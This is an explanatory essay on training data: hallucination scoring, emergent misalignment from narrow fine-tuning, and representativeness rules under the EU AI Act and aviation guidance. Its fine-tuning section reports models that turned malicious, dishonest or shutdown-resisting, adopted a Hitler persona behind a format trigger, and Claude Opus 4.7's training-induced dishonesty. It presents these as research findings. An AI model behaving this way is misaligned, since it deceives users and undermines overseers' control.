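More knowledgeable models less often have to choose between guessing and declining to answer, but no model can avoid that choice entirely. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, points out that some questions are impossible for any model to answer.

The team's remedy is an old one from school exams, a penalty for wrong answers, with the penalty printed in the question. Let a right answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" 0, and a wrong answer −*t*/(1 − *t*). A model that is right with probability *p* can then expect

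*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75 a mistake costs three points, and guessing pays only for a model that is more than 75% likely to be right.

### Four models on 4,326 questions

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the argument on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They first asked four leading models of late 2025 the plain questions. They then added a simple check, in which the model answers twice and abstains unless it judges the two answers consistent. A guess often comes out differently the second time, as Kalai's birthday did. These percentages follow from the scores they report:

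| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers given by three of the models and a third of Claude's. It also removed some right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would leave it out. When the questions included the penalty for a mistake, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. At penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better abstaining every time.

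This is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage a method that works, but weaker evidence that they caused the guessing. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on a third of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro on 1%, although their developers faced the same public leaderboards. (The models ran at default settings, so the table is not a fair comparison between them.) Kalai and colleagues also concede that people rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question. A model could learn to abstain when the question mentions a penalty and keep guessing otherwise.

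Later models differed just as widely. The website Live in the Future lists hallucination rates from around May 2026 on AA-Omniscience, another test of factual knowledge: 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Of the questions a model did not get right, the hallucination rate is the share it answered wrongly instead of holding back. GPT-5.5 got 57% of all questions right, so it was wrong on about 37% and held back on about 6%. By the same measure, GPT-5 would score 86% on SimpleQA and Claude Opus 4.5 about 48%, but the two tests have different questions, so the figures do not show a trend. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

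### The cost of saying anything new

Abstaining is one way to give up calibration. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, considered whether a model could avoid errors by giving it up in some other way, and proved that it could not if it ever says anything new. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. Let |*U*| be the number of possible statements missing from the data, and *K* the largest number of true statements there could be. Das and Srivastava assume, as Kalai and Vempala did, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Then, with probability at least 1 − *d*,

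error rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − *K*/(*d*|*U*|)).

If there are a million unseen statements for every true one, then with 99% probability, at least 99.99% of the model's new statements are false. This result still doesn't apply to a model that answers "I don't know", because that model is only repeating something from its training text.

This formula does not include the amount of training data. Kalai and Vempala's bound became weaker as the data grew, unless they added a further assumption, so enough data might still have eliminated the errors. Das and Srivastava showed that no amount of data can eliminate them in a model that keeps producing new statements. More data can still shrink the missing mass, which leaves a calibrated model with less to make up.

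The 99.99% figure depends heavily on the assumption about unseen statements, which is that the model cannot tell likely ones from unlikely ones. The framework also treats a statement as true if the source could have produced it, so a correct sum that the source never contains would count as an error. The result is therefore about arbitrary facts, and a model that has learned arithmetic can still produce any number of new, correct sums.

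Das and Srivastava tried a slightly more realistic setting, with very simple models that predict each word from the previous few. They trained them on 2,350 short customer reviews. Models that produced more new text also produced more errors, whether people or larger language models did the judging. But the judges decided only whether a text could pass as a review, so the experiment measured coherence and not truth. Das and Srivastava leave open whether the relation holds for modern language models. They also suggest a way out, which is to check a model's new statements and train it on the results. (*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies a related trade-off, between how often a generator errs and how much of a language it covers.)

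### Discoveries come from the missing mass too

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) objects that if all unseen statements were equally likely to be true, a model could hardly ever discover anything. Recent events support this objection. In July 2026 a mathematician working with the model Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, even though no training text contained the counterexample.

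Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a middle category between known facts and arbitrary guesses. This category, the frontier, consists of candidates that the data makes plausible but does not confirm. If a model's frontier candidates are true with average probability γ, it can expect γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for each falsehood, or one discovery for every four falsehoods at γ = 0.2. The missing mass limits both discoveries and falsehoods, so the share of facts seen once, which Kalai and Vempala linked to errors, also limits how much a calibrated model can discover.

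To test this, the team trained two open models to propose chemical formulas with given properties. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once, from none to all, while keeping the number of examples the same. The models then had to name materials that entered a public database only after the training examples were collected. Discoveries rose steadily with the share of combinations seen once. They also rose in a second task, finding a change to a DNA sequence that would produce a given pattern of gene activity. False proposals rose along with discoveries when the models were tested on unseen materials from the same version of the database as the training data.

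The relation disappeared when training made three or five passes over the data instead of one. Uzunoglu and colleagues expected this because repetition worsened calibration, most of all in the sets where many combinations appeared once.

These results do not test the theorem directly, because the Good–Turing estimate applies to random draws and the researchers chose how many combinations would appear once. A set with many such combinations also covers more kinds of material, which could explain the gain by itself. To rule this out, the team built more sets of 10,000 examples that all covered the same 5,000 combinations, and the number of discoveries still rose with the share of combinations seen once.

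However, that control also changed how evenly the examples were spread across combinations. When no combination appeared only once, each of the 5,000 had two examples. When 40% of examples had a combination that appeared only once, 4,000 combinations had one example each and the other 1,000 had six. The improvement may therefore have come partly from the combinations with six examples, which could teach a model how formulas vary when the elements stay the same.

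## Narrow fine-tuning sets that change behaviour elsewhere

The samples described so far lacked something a model needed, but a model can also learn more from a sample than the people who made it intended. The clearest cases come from fine-tuning, in which a model that has already learned from a huge amount of text is trained further on a much smaller set of examples, usually requests paired with the answers the developer wants. A bank might fine-tune a general assistant on a few thousand questions about mortgages. This changes the same internal numbers the model uses for every other subject, so its answers about cooking or politics may change too.

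### Insecure code and bad advice

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on 6,000 programming requests and answers. Each answer contained code with a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. The fine-tuned model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in response to questions unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model behaves in ways its developers did not intend, and in these studies the word mostly covers malicious, illegal or unethical answers.

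Betley's team also built two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code, and models trained on it behaved normally, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the problem. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on this set also behaved normally on the test questions, so the effect of the insecure answers depended on what the user had asked for.

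The effect also occurs with subjects other than code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and added eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and the sets of correct answers did not. When they asked a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice for ten quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

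### Old bird names

Harmless examples can also change behaviour elsewhere. Later in 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on outdated bird names gave it a nineteenth-century persona (a consistent character in which it answers), as Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) recount in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. Old bird names mostly occur in old books, so they are evidence of when a speaker lived, and the model apparently learned the period along with the names.

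Betley's team called such results weird generalisation. In another of their datasets, 90 questions and answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography without naming him. One, for example, gave Wagner as a favourite composer. Someone reading the 90 examples one at a time could have found nothing objectionable. All of them used a distinctive answer format, and the team mixed them with 3,000 ordinary examples. When Dubiński and colleagues trained models on this set and asked for their name in that format, 31% of the answers contained "Hitler". The models also gave misaligned answers to 11% of general questions in that format, but behaved normally without it.

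### Why a general explanation can win

As with the small black dogs, many rules fit the examples. The code answers could come from someone who wishes the user harm, or from an assistant who is helpful with everything except code. A language model's training data contains a great deal of text by malicious people and very little by helpful people who sabotage only Python programs, so the model may learn the broader rule, even though the developer, who sees a dataset about code, expects the narrower one.

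As a toy calculation, suppose that a helpful assistant writes flawed code in one task out of ten, while a malicious speaker and a code-only saboteur write it in every task. Initially, the malicious speaker is a million times less likely than the helpful assistant, and the code-only saboteur is a hundred times less likely than the malicious speaker. By Bayes' rule, each flawed answer multiplies the odds of either bad speaker against the helpful assistant by ten.

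| Flawed answers seen | Helpful assistant | Malicious speaker | Code-only saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9999% | 0.0001% | 0.000001% |
| 6 | 49.8% | 49.8% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 1.0% | 98.0% | 1.0% |
| 6,000 | 0% | 99.0% | 1.0% |

The code-only saboteur never catches up, because both bad speakers predict the flawed code equally well. If the user asks for flawed code to teach a class, the helpful assistant writes it too, so the answers favour nobody. This would explain the legitimate-request control, and Betley's team proposed much the same reason for it. (The numbers are invented, and training a network is not literally an application of Bayes' rule.)

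Wang and colleagues looked for such a speaker inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, and compared the features' activity before and after training on wrong answers. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. They called the strongest the "toxic persona" feature. Increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and decreasing it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. After similar training, reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona.

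In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found features of this kind in four openly available models. Increasing a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. If fine-tuning amplifies a character the model already learned from such stories, it is less surprising that a few thousand examples are enough to change its behaviour elsewhere.

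### Personas or similarity to the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that harmful behaviour spreads from the training examples to similar prompts, as other learned behaviour does. They reject the idea that the model acquires a general evil persona. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 prompts was from the average training prompt in the model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, another model rated how harmful the answers were. Prompts closer to the training data got more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. For answers given before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07.

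The −0.73 makes individual answers look more predictable than they are, since Li and colleagues averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best-performing layer of the network. Their experiment with format is easier to interpret. They wrote the same content as ordinary conversation or as code. For example, a stated love of out-of-tune recorder solos became a Python function that returns that sentence. Training on unpopular tastes like this one also causes misalignment. Changing the format alone reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. A persona account based only on what the examples reveal about the speaker's character would not predict so large a drop.

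Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models that were only told to be evil. In all four fine-tuned models, harmfulness declined with distance from the training data. With the instruction, the correlation between harmfulness and distance ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across models. They conclude that fine-tuning does something different from switching on a persona. But in one of the four models, Olmo, the correlation was nearly the same with the instruction (−0.66) as with fine-tuning (−0.65). Also, an instruction is present in every conversation, whereas a persona learned from examples could appear more strongly in conversations like those examples.

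In its main form, Li's similarity measure depends only on the requests, which are the same in the secure and insecure datasets. It can therefore predict where an effect will be strongest, but not whether the effect will be malice or slightly better programming, because that depends on the answers.

Experiments can separate the persona and similarity accounts by varying the implied speaker and the format independently. Existing experiments come close to this. Replacing insecure code with secure code removes the misalignment, and recasting advice as code weakens it, so neither account is enough by itself. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) offers a way to combine them. It reports that the effects of training under a particular instruction spread more widely when the model's internal state under that instruction is close to its default state.

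Another possibility is that the old persona breaks down without a new one replacing it. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a test in which models answered a questionnaire about moral values while playing eight toxic characters, such as a vengeful prison guard. None of the characters' answers matched those of models trained on insecure code. This is only modest evidence against the persona account, because a model's training text contains many more villains than these eight.

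Some of the disagreement may arise because the effect is unstable. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and finds that stopping training early usually avoided it while preserving more than 90% of performance on the intended task. Wang and colleagues had found that about 200 good examples were enough to reverse the misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similarly quick recovery that was largely due to a difference in answer length. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could make the models misaligned again.

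### Effects that ordinary tests miss

If the developer adds honest answers on other subjects, a generally malicious speaker no longer fits the data. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the usual test questions, and the later GPT-4.1 did so for less than 2.1%.

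The team then asked the fine-tuned GPT-4o the same questions with an instruction to write the answer as text in a Python program, and the rates rose to 25.0% and 43.3%. With only 20% insecure code in the training data, the rates were still 22.3% and 31.2%.

The models had learned something broader than the narrow rule but narrower than the general one. Another of the team's datasets consisted of recipes. A fifth were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal. GPT-4o trained on these recipes gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% were misaligned when a user asked how to make quick money in the maritime industry, a question that a rule about poisoning fish would not cover.

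These results also led to a correction of the 2025 control in which users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose. Dubiński and colleagues put the test questions inside a note about preparing materials for a class, similar to the requests in that dataset. GPT-4.1 trained on the dataset gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while GPT-4.1 trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o reached only 0.3%. Stating a legitimate purpose in the training requests therefore prevents most of the misalignment, but in some models a similar context can trigger what remains.

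### Predicting the effect from the data

Researchers could not easily test whether anyone can predict such effects because only a few dozen examples were known. Ye and colleagues used an automated search to find 6,575 datasets, each with about 150 requests and answers, that produce an unexpected behaviour in a small language model. They looked for eight behaviours, including threatening the user, resisting shutdown, encouraging drunk driving, acting distressed and speaking as if from the nineteenth century. An AI judge found many of the datasets as natural as real fine-tuning data. One dataset consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

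Most of the effects also appeared in models other than the one used in the search. When the team trained five other models on each dataset, 72% of the datasets raised the rate of the intended behaviour in all five. The largest of these models had 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Machine learning researchers then read 64 of the datasets and guessed which of the eight behaviours each would cause. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check were right in 63% of 168 trials. Random guesses would have been right 50% of the time, because most datasets caused several behaviours and naming any one of them counted as correct. A frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right in 86% of trials.

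This scoring partly explains the gap between people and the model. About 67% of the datasets made models more likely to resist shutdown, so someone who gave that answer every time would have done slightly better than the researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol gave it often. When only the behaviour that the search had aimed for counted as correct, the model still outscored the researchers, 57% to 21%, with chance at 12.5%. But it missed the intended effect in more than four datasets out of ten, even though it could choose from a list of eight possibilities, which a developer reading a new dataset would not have.

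Reading a dataset is therefore a poor way to find out what a model will learn from it, even for experts who know that something is wrong. Checking its proportions doesn't solve the problem either, since the Hitler examples were a small minority and reducing the share of insecure code mainly hid its effect. Even if a dataset had the right mix of subjects and users, and no false or offensive answers, a model could still learn something about the speaker that nobody intended. Developers have to train a model on the data and test it, including with prompts that resemble the training examples. Early measurements may help, since *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that a trained trait's frequency in its own domain often has a regular relationship with its frequency in others.

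### Artificial examples and a commercial one

Nearly all of these datasets are artificial. Language models wrote most of the bad advice, and Ye and colleagues searched for datasets with side effects, so the number of examples does not show how often ordinary data has such effects. Ye and colleagues also report that many of the effects were modest and that some disappeared when they repeated the training. When Wang and colleagues used data written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

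The best-known commercial case is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model. Ye and colleagues attribute its dishonesty to a "business skill dataset". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 4.8, instead refers to training environments, simulated tasks in which a model acts and receives a score. According to Anthropic, training "that focused on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents" inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour in Opus 4.7, including dishonesty. Anthropic removed this training for Opus 4.8.

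Anthropic's account is good evidence that side effects can reach a released product, but it includes no figure for how much dishonesty the training caused. The effect may also be less surprising than the laboratory results, because bluffing can help in a negotiation, so training that rewards good deals could encourage dishonesty fairly directly. A flaw in a Python program has no obvious connection to praising Nazis.

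Removing the training made the model worse at running a simulated business. In Vending-Bench 2, where a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 at its highest effort setting and Opus 4.8 with $2,992. Opus 4.8 did not repeat its predecessor's misconduct, but it fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals.

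## Representative data as a legal and safety requirement

Developers may have to prove that a dataset is representative even if they cannot predict what a model will learn from it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires this for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. *Data and its governance in the European Regulation on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Spain's open-data portal, datos.gob.es, lists medical software, recruitment systems and biometric identification as examples.

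### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 of the Act covers the data that a provider, usually the company that develops a system, uses to train, tune and test it. The amended text, published online as the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires these data to be "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose. The data must also be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible", and have appropriate statistical properties for the groups of people on whom the system is meant to be used.

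The data must also take account of the place and setting of use. This requirement fits the evidence from chest X-rays, where a network that treated men and women almost equally in California did not do so in Boston. Providers must state what they assume the data represent, examine the data for harmful biases, and identify gaps and ways to address them. If a high-risk system does not learn from data, for example because programmers wrote all its rules, Article 10 applies only to the data used to test it.

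According to *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023), an earlier, stricter draft required data to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete, though it was often unclear what this meant in practice. Hardly any real dataset could have met that standard. The word "sufficiently" makes the requirement achievable but doesn't specify how representative the data must be.

The answer depends partly on the intended purpose. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a collection in which every cat is indoors beside a food bowl and every dog is outside on grass. The bowls are a serious bias if the task is to tell cats from dogs, but not if it is to detect animals eating.

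A system's purpose does not determine whether its data should reflect how often each condition occurs in use or only cover every condition. Cappi and colleagues, who work for companies such as Thales and the French railway SNCF, want the test set to contain each operating condition in the proportion expected in use, because test results have to predict real performance. They think the training set should cover the same conditions but may contain extra examples of critical ones, such as take-off and landing. Article 10 seems to allow this, since providers can meet its requirements with a combination of datasets.

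Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper from the same research programme, discuss going further and requiring only the test set to be representative. The idea was very controversial within their group. Engineers might discover a weak training set only late in development, and they would lose one level of checking.

### The Digital Omnibus

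No provider has to comply with Article 10 yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

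The Omnibus left the phrase "sufficiently representative" unchanged. It moved the rules on using sensitive personal data to detect bias from Article 10 to a new Article 4a, which applies to many more organisations.

### A standard still in draft

Companies often show that they comply with EU product rules by following an official European standard, which creates a legal presumption of compliance. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing one on datasets, prEN 18284. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence – Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, its scope includes metrics and methods for assessing representativeness. The project began in September 2024, according to DIN, the German standards body.

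In July 2026 the standard and a companion standard on bias were still under development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. The standard on quality management had already come out. ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that ongoing projects are confidential and that each standard goes through a public enquiry before adoption. Providers therefore have no settled European definition of "sufficiently representative".

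Davenport (2025), who was then leading the working group, outlined the draft's main chapters in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. They cover governance, raw data, labels, release, maintenance and use. None of the headings mentions representativeness. The outline of the bias standard includes a note beside "measures of bias" that help is welcome.

ISO/IEC's international standard *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024) treats representativeness, balance and diversity as separate qualities. European standards bodies adopted it unchanged in May 2025 as EN ISO/IEC 5259-2:2025. Each organisation chooses which qualities to measure and sets its own criteria for passing, which may be numerical or descriptive, so two companies could both follow the standard and disagree on whether the same dataset passes.

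### Prescribed distributions in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published more specific guidance for AI in aircraft, though it only anticipates future rules. Engineers first define an operational design domain, the set of conditions under which a system is designed to work, such as a range of speeds and altitudes. They then prescribe a distribution over that domain. Data are representative if they follow the prescribed distribution, and complete if they contain the necessary combinations of conditions. EASA suggests statistical tests for representativeness but sets no threshold for passing them.

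*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) turns the first property into a procedure and applies it to two neural networks that advise a pilot how to avoid another aircraft. One recommends turns, and the other climbing or descending. The data were 1.97 million rows from earlier simulations.

For each parameter, an engineer chooses a target distribution, preferably from real flights. If there are none, the engineer can use reference simulations, then physical assumptions, then expert opinion. The next step is to divide the parameter's range into bins, usually 100, and check that each bin contains at least one data point. Finally, the engineer compares the share *Q* of the data in each bin with the target share *P*, using two measures:

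*D* = Σ *P* × log(*P*/*Q*)

*V* = √(Σ (*Q* − *P*)²/*P*).

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and *V* is Cramér's V. Both are zero for a perfect match. If the target is 50% in each of two bins and the data have 90% and 10%, *D* is 0.51 and *V* is 0.8. Stefani and colleagues count a *D* of at least 0.5 or a *V* of at least 0.4 as a failure, but these limits are their own suggestions.

EASA also lists the chi-squared test, which checks whether chance could explain a difference between the data and its target. With this much data, the test rejected every parameter, including one that matched its target almost perfectly. Similarly, a coin that lands heads 50.2% of the time would fail a fairness test after 1.97 million tosses, although the difference would hardly matter to anyone.

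These are the results for the eight parameters:

| Parameter | Target | Bins filled | *D* | *V* as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | Bell curve | 89.65% | 1.04 | 0.17 |
| Own vertical speed | Bell curve | 64.35% | 1.55 | 0.24 |
| Time to closest approach (vertical system) | Even | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.0013 |
| Distance to the other aircraft | Even | 100% | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| Bearing | Even | 99.41% | 1.12 | 0.28 |
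| Relative heading | Even | 95.29% | 1.16 | 0.56 |
| Other aircraft's speed | Even | 100% | 0.044 | 0.020 |
| Time to closest approach (horizontal system) | Even | 100% | 0.0019 | 0.0060 |

Four parameters pass. The other four have a *D* above 1 and empty bins, and empty bins alone are enough to fail a parameter under the study's rule. Three of these four appear to do better on *V*, but the reported values look about ten times too small. When differences are small, *D* is roughly *V*²/2, so the *D* of 0.024 for distance implies a *V* of about 0.22, not 0.021. The study's discussion mentions also dividing by the degrees of freedom, which are 99 for 100 bins, and √99 is about 10. Without that division, the *V* for relative altitude would be about 1.7, which clearly fails.

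A failure may be due to the target rather than the data. In most of the simulated encounters, the two aircraft were within 500 feet of each other in altitude, while the target curve extended to 2,800 feet. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that real encounters also cluster at small differences in altitude, so the target may have been wrong. They set the targets using expert opinion and assumptions because they were demonstrating a method, and nobody had designed the simulations to be representative. Likewise, a pass shows only that the data agree with what the engineers assumed.

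### Every parameter right and one combination missing

Checking one parameter at a time can also miss the cases that matter most. Suppose that in 20% of encounters the other aircraft is at nearly the same altitude, and that in 20% the system detects it with fewer than 15 seconds left. If these conditions are independent, both occur in 4% of encounters. An engineer checks 1,000 simulated encounters against these figures.

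| Encounter | Expected in operation | In the data |
|---|---|---|
| Same altitude, little time | 40 | 0 |
| Same altitude, more time | 160 | 200 |
| Different altitude, little time | 160 | 200 |
| Different altitude, more time | 640 | 600 |
| **All at the same altitude** | **200** | **200** |
| **All with little time** | **200** | **200** |

Both parameters match exactly, so *D* and *V* are zero for each. But the data contain no encounter where the other aircraft is at the same altitude and there is little time to react. If the system fails in half of those encounters and succeeds in all others, it will fail in 2% of real encounters and in none of the tests.

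Quotas in surveys have the same weakness, as *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) points out.

Stefani and colleagues did not assess how the parameters vary together. They leave combinations to a separate completeness check, which covers pairs of parameters, as EASA anticipates. That check would find the empty row in the table, but it could still miss a combination of three conditions. Suppose the other aircraft can come from the left or the right, and each aircraft can be climbing or descending. A dataset has 250 encounters of each of these kinds:

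- from the right, both climbing
- from the right, both descending
- from the left, own aircraft climbing and the other descending
- from the left, own aircraft descending and the other climbing

The data contain no encounter in which another aircraft descends from the right while the pilot's own is climbing, even though every pair of conditions occurs 250 times, as it would if all eight combinations were equally common.

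Checking every combination soon becomes impossible, as it did for pairs of concepts in photo captions. The horizontal system has four parameters with 100 bins and one with 20, giving two billion combinations. Even if each of the 1.97 million rows had a different combination, the data would fill only 0.1% of them. Engineers therefore have to decide which combinations could be dangerous and look for those. They can also use physical knowledge to argue that some combinations cannot occur or that the system will behave similarly in neighbouring bins.

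### Unknown populations and bounded purposes

Someone could object that these checks never show representativeness. Delseny and colleagues state the principle behind the objection: if nobody knows how a population is distributed, nobody can demonstrate that a sample from it is representative. (Neyman's random samples avoid this difficulty, but they require a complete sampling frame.)

The usual reply is that an engineer only needs to show that a dataset represents the conditions for which the system is intended, not all flying or all medicine. The engineer doesn't need a complete record of those conditions to compare them with the dataset. According to *Data Quality Assessment* (2024), summary statistics are often sufficient.

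Delseny and colleagues give breast cancer screening as a favourable case. One collection has nearly 90,000 mammograms, all of the same part of the body and taken with rigorous calibration. The images vary mainly with a few factors, such as age, genetics, body size and the presence of cancer, so researchers can select a sample balanced on those factors. Delseny and colleagues consider the same approach futile for recognising objects in video of open surroundings, unless engineers severely restrict where the system may operate.

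The reply works for claims such as "the data include women of every age invited to screening, in the right proportions". It works less well for combinations of factors, because summary statistics usually describe them one at a time. It also assumes somebody has listed the right factors. A list for chest X-rays might include age, sex and scanner type but omit the chest drains that made a collapsed lung so easy to detect.

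Such checks are therefore better at revealing a bad dataset than at certifying a good one. Delseny and colleagues similarly think that nobody can guarantee in advance that a set of images is representative, but that engineers can detect some failures. They also mention a method from ecology, in which researchers keep sampling until they stop finding new species. As with the missing mass, a lack of new species is evidence only about the place being sampled.

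Limiting a system's purpose helps only if users respect the limit. Cappi and colleagues recommend collecting enough information while the system is in use to check that conditions still match the defined domain. They also want users to keep the same kind of sensors that produced the original data. Delseny and colleagues say that if engineers do not fully know the domain, they must restrict how the model is used.

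### Datasheets

Engineers can at least document what they cannot measure. A datasheet is a standard set of questions about a dataset, including who made it, why and how. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard propose adding questions about the target population, the intended use, and whether the builders aimed for reflection or coverage. They also want the sampling described in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* extends a similar form, the data card, to cover the requirements of the draft AI Act.

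These questions overlap with Article 10, which requires providers to state what they assume their data represent and to identify gaps. A good datasheet can therefore supply part of the evidence for compliance. The one for Sony's consent-based face dataset does this by listing the dataset's gaps.

The datasheet form does not ensure that builders answer so carefully. The NeurIPS papers that called their data representative without any support are only an indirect hint that some do not, because a paper may omit what its datasheet includes. A complete datasheet can also be wrong about whether the data are representative. The builders of the collision-avoidance data could have truthfully reported that every parameter matched its target, as in the example above, and the dangerous encounters would still have been missing.

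### The privacy cost of including a small group

To find out whether a system makes more mistakes on one ethnic group, an engineer has to know which people belong to that group. EU law gives special protection to data on ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation, so trying to comply with non-discrimination law can create a problem under data protection law. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) examines this conflict.

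The privacy risk also falls unevenly. Suppose a city has 500,000 people, of whom 5,000 belong to a minority, and a developer wants records of 1,000 people from the minority and 1,000 from the majority. The developer needs records from one in five members of the minority but only one in 495 of everyone else. Each member of the minority is therefore 99 times as likely to be in the dataset, and so to be harmed if it leaks. Members of the minority may also gain the most from the lower error rate, but the people who benefit from the system need not be the people whose records were used to train it.

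Article 4a allows providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only where "strictly necessary". As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* sets out, they must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
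- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The provider deletes the data after correcting the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The provider records why the sensitive data were necessary.

These conditions were already in the original Act, but they are hard to turn into a procedure. Davenport's working group was not drafting a standard for them, partly because they limit a permission rather than require anyone to collect the data. Davenport also asked how anyone could standardise a phrase such as "strictly necessary".

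The Omnibus extended the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. A hospital could now rely on it to check whether a diagnostic model works equally well for its own patients of different ethnic backgrounds. The Commission had proposed a wider permission in 2025. The EU's two data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS, supported the general aim of simplifying the rules but recommended in January 2026 that such use remain strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards, the National Law Review reported. The final text keeps the "strictly necessary" condition for everyone and specifies that the extension does not oblige anyone to look for bias.

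The duty to delete sensitive data limits the harm from a leak, but it makes later checks harder. Cappi and colleagues recommend that engineers be able to restore any data used to train or test a model. If a provider has deleted the ethnicity labels, it cannot repeat the comparison between groups after updating the model. It would have to ask people for the same information again, and members of a small group would again be the most likely to be asked.

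## What the way a sample was drawn can guarantee

None of the checks in the AI Act or the aviation guidance proves anything about instances outside a dataset. Mathematicians have proved some results about such instances, but each depends on an assumption, usually about how the sample was drawn. Without any assumption, the instances outside the dataset could be anything, whatever the dataset contains.

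### Rules that fit the data equally well

In 1739, the philosopher David Hume asked what reasoning leads people who have always found bread nourishing to expect the same of the next loaf. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs his argument as a dilemma. Logic alone cannot justify the expectation, because a poisonous loaf would involve no contradiction. Experience cannot justify it either, because any argument from experience already assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Hume thought that such expectations come from habit rather than reason, and that they usually serve people well.

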